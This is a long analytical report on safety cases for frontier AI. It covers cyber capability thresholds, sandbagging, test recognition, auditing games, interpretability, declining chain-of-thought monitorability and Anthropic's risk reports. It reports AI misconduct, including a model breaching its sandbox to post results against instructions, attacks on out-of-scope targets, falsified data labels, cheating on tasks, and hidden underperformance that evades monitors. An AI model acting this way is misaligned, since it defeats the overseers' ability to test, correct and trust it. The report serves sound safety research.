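OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

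| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | OpenAI could not rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

The December judgement, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), was in effect a short inability argument. OpenAI said that past severe attacks had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It tested for all three and concluded that the model was not consistent enough. It also expected models to cross the High threshold soon.

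Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, though its results on two of them had hardly changed. It matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag exercises and scored 90% on the consistency test, up from 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each on that test, so the gain amounts to about three attempts in 102, which could easily be luck.

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but Fortune (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the first model that "hits" that level. In *Model Evaluation*, the security firm Irregular described the High label as a conservative choice, since the model completed none of the scenarios in one of its tests. That choice makes sense because, if OpenAI had waited for proof of danger, it could have kept using an argument that its own tests no longer supported.

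In August, OpenAI again acted before it was certain, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was Critical. By then, experts had seen Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

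Outside tests gave a more mixed result. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. One success is enough to disprove a claim that a model can't do something, so the successes in OpenAI's tests would refute an argument that Astra was below Critical, however many failures Irregular recorded. A developer who had only Irregular's results might have tried to make that argument.

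### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. Goemans and colleagues ask testers to refine their prompts, give the model tools and train it on examples until further effort brings little improvement. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker, since a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no tester has seen.

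AISI's results show that limiting a model's effort can make the model look less capable than it is. To keep scores comparable over time, AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On the simulated networks, models could use 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger allowance to improve their scores further.

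Safety training can also make a model look weaker than it is. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a limited safe answer to 30% of the questions, so its score appeared to drop. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts such responses as correct.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra attempts don't help then, because a model that recognises a test could hold back every time. The calculation for ten failures assumes that the model tries as hard in the test as it would in use.

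Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be able to do this. Their main safeguard was to train the model on examples of the task done well, which should bring out a hidden ability. They reasoned that a model could resist such training only after a sudden, significant jump in capability. The safeguard therefore depends on ruling out such a jump, the kind of event that makes safety cases for AI difficult. It can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as poor training examples.

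OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI had no evidence from these tests that the model does so unasked. Developers could previously dismiss sandbagging with another inability argument, that models weren't capable of it, but that argument no longer holds for Astra.

### Margins, repeated tests and triggers for revision

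One way to address these problems is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, so that some undetected ability or later improvement does no harm. OpenAI used its three tests this way in February. It considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High, and it strengthened its safeguards as soon as a model passed.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. A developer who wanted a year's margin at that rate would have set the threshold at about 35% of the dangerous task length. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and at that rate the same margin would last only about seven months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

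Another reply is to repeat the tests at set points during training. This could catch a gain like the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview before anyone relied on the newer one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a similar precaution, in which OpenAI held back its largest training run while it tested smaller ones. But repeated tests work only while they are hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so AISI could not use them to measure further improvement.

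Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases in 2024. They applied the safety performance indicators used for driverless cars to the cyber template, so that the developer must review a claim when a linked measurement crosses a set limit. Possible triggers include the first time any company's model finishes The Last Ones, or a new prompting technique that sharply raises scores on public tests.

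Goemans and colleagues had already called for a revision procedure, and Feakins and colleagues regard continual revision as a normal part of any safety case. A good trigger for revision would shorten the time a developer relies on an argument that no longer holds, but it would not provide a new argument, which the developer might need within weeks.

### Putting a number on confidence

The template treats each claim as simply true or false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how confident a decision-maker should be in the whole argument. They took a small fragment of the template with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the doubts about them are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven. To reach 95%, each component needs about 99.3%, since

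0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95

Adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%). If each component had 95% confidence, which scientists often accept for a single result, overall confidence would be about 70%.

For comparison, testers would need 97 failures in a row to be 99.3% confident that a model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. Those failures would support only the component about test results, and further attempts would not increase confidence that the exercises resemble real attacks.

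For components like that one, someone has to estimate a probability. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, and used language models as the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate. They found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought the attempt improved a safety case by showing which doubts mattered most. They also recommended that outsiders look for flaws in the case.

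A safety case would justify more confidence if it had several separate arguments for the same claim. Two independent arguments that each deserved 80% confidence would together justify 96%, for the same reason that two independent hydraulic systems are safer than one. But most arguments that a model can't carry out a cyberattack rely on similar tests and similar elicitation, so they could easily be wrong together.

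### What takes over once inability fails

Once a model is able to cause a harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent it or that the model will not attempt it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards that came with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

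OpenAI says that with Astra it must guard against both malicious users and harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. Against malicious users, it combines refusals, monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would still have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so the argument depends heavily on the other safeguards.

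These safeguards are much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because users can run it without monitoring and train it not to refuse. AISI found in 2026 that one such model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025. The developer of a downloadable model may therefore lose the inability argument only months after the leading companies do, and would have weaker safeguards to rely on instead.

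To test whether Astra would take unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, but says that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

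## Whether alignment can be verified: what experiments show

To argue that a capable model won't attempt harm, a developer needs evidence of good behaviour in tests and also needs to know how the model will behave in situations unlike the tests, with better tools and longer tasks, and when it may have detected that someone is watching.

A wing bends by the same amount under a given load whether or not an engineer is watching, and a valve that sticks in service will also stick in an inspection that reproduces the same conditions. But a language model may behave differently when tested, because odd wording or a suspiciously convenient temptation in the prompt may reveal the test.

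Developers normally learn about a model's tendencies by testing it, but a model that can sabotage tests could also spoil the evidence that it hasn't sabotaged them. Anthropic called this a "recursive challenge" in 2024, when it sketched hypothetical safety arguments for models more capable than those of the time.

### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned. It runs a test that an aligned model passes 99% of the time. If a misaligned model passes with probability q, then after a pass the chance that this model is misaligned is

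(0.1 × q) ÷ (0.1 × q + 0.9 × 0.99)

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 2% |
| 90% | About 9% |
| 99% | 10% |

Aligned models do equally well in every row, so how much the developer learns from a pass depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to fail. In the last row, the developer learns nothing from a pass.

Further tests help a great deal if the model has an independent chance of failing each one. In the first row, five passes would then lower the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 25,000. But if half of misaligned models recognise every test and always pass, while the other half pass 20% of the time, one pass lowers the chance from 10% to 6.3% and five lower it to 5.5%. No number of passes can take it below 5%, because almost all the remaining doubt is about models that recognise tests, and more tests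 of the same kind can't remove it.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real value of q for a frontier model. Measuring it directly would require frontier models already known to be misaligned. Researchers instead measure how well models recognise tests, or give models a hidden flaw and see whether auditors can find it.

### Failures nobody had tested for

A model can also pass its tests and misbehave later without having recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it.

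In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results publicly. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

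OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews each task as a whole, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the misconduct they missed to be minor. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

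The old tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, but were no longer enough once a new model could work for longer. Limited release is a sensible response when the first failures are small and easy to see, as these mostly were. It offers less protection against a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the record's score.

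They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would get a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 for the oldest of its three models to 0.89 for the newest, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Google's newest model was also its best.

These results depend on the method. A question that works well on one model may do little better than chance on another, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. An earlier study used the same questions for every model, which can understate a model's score by up to 0.08. Records written by Claude Opus 4.5 also looked more like real use to every model than records written by other models. A tester who took all the examples of real use from one company's models could therefore get a misleading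 ranking.

Even the best model made mistakes in telling tests from real use, which gives developers some protection. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it had the slightest suspicion of being tested would pass nearly every test, but it would also behave well in much of its real work. It would be dangerous in the situations it confidently recognised as real, which are the hardest for testers to imitate.

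Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about this unprompted or act on it. Other researchers look for remarks about testing in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in which the model schemed. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In OpenAI's o3, reasoning about how the model would be graded emerged from training for capability alone.

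The number of times models mention being tested is a lower limit on how often they recognise a test, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't reason in writing mention testing less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it.

### What Astra's good results can support

OpenAI published its evidence on the alignment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. To make one test as realistic as possible, it used 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had already given its models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. Another model simulated the software tools. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

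Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is evidence against the idea that Astra behaved better only when it suspected a test, though Astra may have had suspicions it didn't write down.

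OpenAI identified misconduct by reading the models' chains of thought, and it also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the drop in flags may therefore reflect less evidence in the chains of thought rather than less misconduct.

Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the first of these settings. Apollo had only three days for the work, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, so it could not tell which row of the table above applied.

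Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret. AISI gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes it correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

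But a developer can't rely on that explanation. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated, then went beyond their instructions. AISI has begun further experiments on how such beliefs affect Astra's actions.

### Auditors looking for a planted flaw

An auditing exercise avoids part of this difficulty because its organisers know the right answer. One team prepares models, some with a hidden flaw, and another team tries to identify the flawed ones. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, which inspired a harder one led by AISI. The AISI exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

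The preparing team made five models. It trained two of them to imitate a much weaker model unless their input contained a particular trigger. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, and the other, Oak, only on hacking exercises. The remaining three performed at full ability. The team gave two of these honest models odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to see whether the auditors would raise false alarms.

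In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours between them. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. They classified one model in five correctly. They thought each honest model was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models on correct answers. Cedar's scores rose sharply after a single example, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The auditors also became less suspicious of one honest model but lost confidence in their correct judgement about Oak, so they finished with two right out of five. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, but when the researchers did so afterwards, one correct example restored its full performance.

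With five models, the scores are weak evidence, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The auditors' confident approval of Cedar is stronger evidence, because they had studied it closely and had reasons for their view. They had seen a strong model make a weak model's mistakes, and nothing in its answers showed that it could do better.

The exercise gives some support to Goemans and colleagues' remedy for hidden abilities, which is to train the model on examples of the task. This worked on both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in scores doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. A developer can still use the training to measure how dangerous a model is, but to decide whether the model is trustworthy, the developer needs to know whether it was hiding abilities.

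Taylor and colleagues warn that these artificial sandbaggers may differ from real ones. The models learned to underperform through direct training, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have noticed. A model that adopted the strategy by itself might be easier to catch because it may need such reasoning, or harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods. The experiment was also limited to tasks with clear right answers and to two sandbaggers made from the same original model.

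### Evidence from inside the model

Since behaviour can mislead, researchers also study a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its nodes while it works. This field is called interpretability. One simple tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights researchers adjust until it separates two kinds of case, such as honest and deceptive answers.

Li and colleagues review several results of this kind. Researchers used probes to detect whether Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, was processing a test or real use. Others found that such signals grow predictably stronger with size across four families of open models. Several groups altered the activations linked to awareness of testing, which changed the models' safety-related behavior. In those experiments, the signal affected what the models did and wasn't only a by-product.

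The AISI exercise was a harder test because the auditors didn't know which models were sandbagging. Their probes correctly indicated deception by one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, which the auditors hadn't detected by reading its answers. But the probes also reacted to an honest model's habit of using double negatives. The auditors gave the probes little weight because they couldn't easily tell what a score meant or how high it had to be to cause concern. They would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes.

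Anthropic's sketches from 2024 include a full argument based on interpretability. Its developers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Break the model's activations down into a large set of "features", each of which tends to be active when a particular concept is involved.
2. Identify the features connected with deception, secret plans and sabotage.
3. Watch those features while the model is in use, and end the session if one of the most worrying becomes active.
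4. Alter the features connected with truth so that the model treats the statement "this is a test" as true, then do the same with "nobody is monitoring this", and compare its behaviour.
5. Build several deliberately misaligned models and check that the worrying features are active whenever those models misbehave, and that switching the features off prevents it.

The fourth step addresses the problem in the table, because a misaligned model should be much less likely to pass if the developers can convince it that nobody is watching. The developers must also keep the features out of training. Otherwise, training might make the features look harmless without removing the plans they were supposed to reveal.

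All the results in the sketch were hypothetical, and Anthropic said none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The hardest part is showing that the list of features is complete enough. A lift inspector checking a brake for cracks knows what a crack looks like and where one could be, but developers who find no active "deception" feature would still have to rule out a harmful plan that uses features they had labelled as something else or never found. Tests on deliberately misaligned models help only to the extent that those models resemble one that becomes misaligned by accident.

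Interpretability can already support some claims that a model has a particular property, such as sensitivity to signs of testing. But a claim that a model has no harmful intentions needs evidence that nothing relevant was missed, which none of these experiments provides.

### The decline of readable reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is easier than interpreting its activations, and it is especially useful when the model's actions alone are ambiguous. An attempt to delete a database is visible in the action, but when a model does badly on a safety test, its reasoning may be the only evidence of whether it was trying. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

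Several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported when Astra came out. OpenAI's own tests had just found a substantial fall in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals about misconduct. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that monitors did significantly worse at most output lengths, even when they could also see Astra's actions.

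Two changes in Astra's abilities seem to be involved. Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning, and AISI's results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. It also has more control over what its chain of thought contains, and unlike in earlier models, this control increased markedly during reinforcement learning. The two changes occurred together, but OpenAI has not established the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that the model's new architecture is not the cause.

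Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network more than once. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

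There are reasons not to overstate the decline. Astra avoided detection mostly when instructed to, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text. Any misconduct that requires long written reasoning should therefore still leave traces. OpenAI's behavioural tests also suggest that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol did.

That last reassurance is weaker than it looks. OpenAI would like good behaviour and readable reasoning to be separate lines of evidence, so that one could expose a mistake in the other. But as Astra's reasoning became less revealing, OpenAI relied more on the behavioural tests, and Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

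OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. It also said that if future models decline to a similar extent, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misconduct. Pachocki wrote for OpenAI in November that he expects the main auditing methods to degrade further as models improve, and models to become more aware of both testing and training.

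### What no set of tests can establish

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why behavioural tests may fail however many the developer runs. It considers a model whose behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with testing. Even an unreliable signal, such as a slight difference between how testers and ordinary users write, meets the paper's definition.

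Suppose model A is aligned, and model B behaves exactly like A when the signal indicates a test but pursues something else when it does not. If every test carries the signal, A and B produce the same results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. In the Bayesian example, a misaligned model like B passes as often as an aligned one, so passing leaves the probability of misalignment at 10%.

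To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro built a small example by training Llama-3.2-3B, using ordinary methods, to comply perfectly when a prompt made clear that it was a test. The model behaved differently when a prompt conveyed the same purpose only indirectly. The example doesn't show that any commercial model works this way. The proof applies only to models that can make the distinction, and it assumes that testers see only behaviour. Evidence from inside the model could, in principle, separate A from B.

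Other results concern any method of checking, including reading a model's code. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program's outputs have a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof works by contradiction. If a perfect alignment checker existed, we could use it to determine whether any program P ever finishes. We would build an AI that first runs P and behaves in an aligned way only if P finishes, then check whether that AI is aligned. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine whether every P finishes, so the checker can't exist.

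The theorem is about arbitrary programs. It rules out one procedure that works for all of them, but it doesn't prevent engineers from proving something about a particular program, as they did with the ACAS Xu networks. Melo and colleagues point out that a network with a fixed number of steps and a limited input always finishes, so someone could, in theory, check every input, but in practice there are far too many. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2<sup>8,000</sup> possible values, or about 10<sup>2,408</sup>. An AI agent that repeatedly acts on its own output may also never finish, unless its developers limit the number of steps.

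Two recommended approaches are building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, and checking each output as it appears and replacing any that fails. The second works for any system that is certain to finish running, but someone still has to write a rule for deciding which outputs are aligned.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that no procedure can certify a property across all finite systems, even though each system can be checked separately in principle. It also argues that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself.

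This disagreement matters less to a developer than it may seem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single, fixed, finite system can in principle be checked at a given moment, though the work may be impossibly long. A developer usually has one model with fixed parameters and can repeat the check when it changes them. The practical obstacles are the size of the model and the lack of a precise mathematical statement of "aligned" to prove. The theoretical problem would become more pressing if AI systems began to modify themselves faster than anyone could repeat the checks.

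### Narrower claims

These results need not apply to a claim with clear limits. Santos-Grueiro accepts that well-designed tests can find specific failures and bound how often they occur under the tested conditions. Engineers make the same kind of claim about a lift or an aircraft within its operating domain.

In OpenAI's simulation, for example, none of Astra's 54,218 tasks received a level 4 flag, which marks actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the arithmetic used for aircraft, the true rate of level 4 flags on tasks like these is below about 1 in 18,000, with 95% confidence. If employees gave Astra a million such tasks, there could still be as many as 55 level 4 flags.

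Even this modest claim assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones, that Astra acts in real use as it did in the simulation, and that the monitor notices misconduct when it happens. OpenAI gathered evidence on the second assumption by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to tell the original ending from Astra's simulated version in each pair. It chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The third assumption depends on monitorability, which is declining.

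The claim also applies only to Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on OpenAI's alignment tests. After a jump in capability, the developer may have to repeat the checks with weaker tools, because the new model may need to write down less of its reasoning.

### Open questions

Researchers would need to answer at least these questions before a developer could rest a safety case mainly on alignment:

- How often would a misaligned frontier model pass the tests now in use? Models with planted flaws give only a rough idea.
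- When a model recognises a test, how much does that change what it does?
- Can developers keep making tests that models can't distinguish from real use, for example by replaying real work, as models get better at noticing the difference?
- How could anyone show that a set of internal signals is complete enough for the absence of a warning to mean that the model is safe?
- Why did Astra's chain of thought become less revealing, and can OpenAI reverse the change without teaching its models to write reasoning that only looks honest?
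- Which evidence about one model's alignment still applies to its successor, and how large a change in capability makes it worthless?

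## Anthropic's risk reports, and who should judge them

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a full safety case based on alignment. Since October 2025, it has argued in a series of reports that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Outsiders can follow the argument and identify the steps they doubt, but they have no power to reject it, because Anthropic both writes the argument and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

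### From sketches to regular reports

By 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable, called for safety cases for some future models. Nobody knew how to write one for a model that might deceive its testers, so Anthropic sketched three. All three were for a developer that could no longer rule out that its model was able to sabotage the company's work, behave differently in tests, or defeat the systems that monitor it. One sketch relied on interpretability, one on control and one on the incentives that training creates. Anthropic thought a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but it gave no figure because the evidence for one didn't exist yet.

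Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, tried the exercise on real models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties the policy might later impose. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed the result. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three general claims on which the argument depended:

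- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The claims about reliability and hiding are inability arguments, so they were likely to weaken as models improved. Anthropic ran into this problem within months. Its policy required a case about misalignment once a model could do the work of its entry-level researchers. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this work, but admitted that the ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment depended on more subjective judgements than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model without waiting for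 a model to reach the threshold.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy. It requires regular Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz complains that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. Anthropic has used that flexibility, revising the new policy four times in less than five months by the time *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. One revision changed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and another clarified that Anthropic can pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

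Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment has risen over the series.

| Date | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
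| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The April wording comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the August change. Anthropic had not found a flaw in a particular step of its argument. Mowshowitz goes through the report in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* and quotes Anthropic's view that the arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

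He also knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". Unlike aviation's classes of failure, Anthropic's ratings have no numbers attached, so a reader can't tell how much the risk rose in August, or what evidence would have raised the rating to "medium".

### The argument of August 2026

The August report is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July 2026. The most capable model it covers is Model 2, an internal Anthropic model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The report addresses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most detailed.

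The harm begins when a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might spoil safety research, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself to outside computers, or distort decisions in a major government.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it can influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. Scheming therefore counts even if the output looks harmless. The definition covers the cases that worry people most, but it also means nobody can directly confirm that a model is free of misalignment.

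For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

It then makes a separate claim about most of the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Chance high, because examples exist; expected harm low | Low |
| Unknown, and present across many situations | Chance very low; no estimate of the harm | Somewhat low |
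| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Low, taking chance and harm together | Low |

The evidence for the known kind is the misconduct Anthropic has already seen, which seemed to come from models trying too hard to finish their assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden aim, but it concedes that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident at AISI involving Mythos 5.

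The evidence against unknown, widespread misalignment is that earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, never showed it. Anthropic has also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their behaviour was easy to spot. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident that this experience would apply to unintended misalignment. For misalignment that appears only in particular situations, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough.

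Nearly all of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against their overseers without leaving evidence. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when they are unlikely to be caught. Without this claim, the absence of visible misconduct would be weak evidence against hidden misconduct. Anthropic admits that it might be wrong about these abilities and that many of its other claims would then fail too.

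This is the problem of two hydraulic systems that can fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of widespread misalignment is 1 in 1,000 and that Anthropic would fail to prevent a tenth of the harm. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000. If the models do have strong covert capabilities, Anthropic would be worse both at noticing misalignment and at stopping the harm, so the figures might be 1 in 50 and nine-tenths, which give a product 180 times as large. If there is even a 10% chance that the models have such capabilities, the overall estimate becomes

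0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 18/1,000 ≈ 19/10,000

or about 19 times the original. Most of the risk would then come from the possibility that one central claim is false.

### Would Anthropic notice?

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it did serious damage, that some of those attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitoring caught one attempt in ten at random, the chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts would be

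1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%

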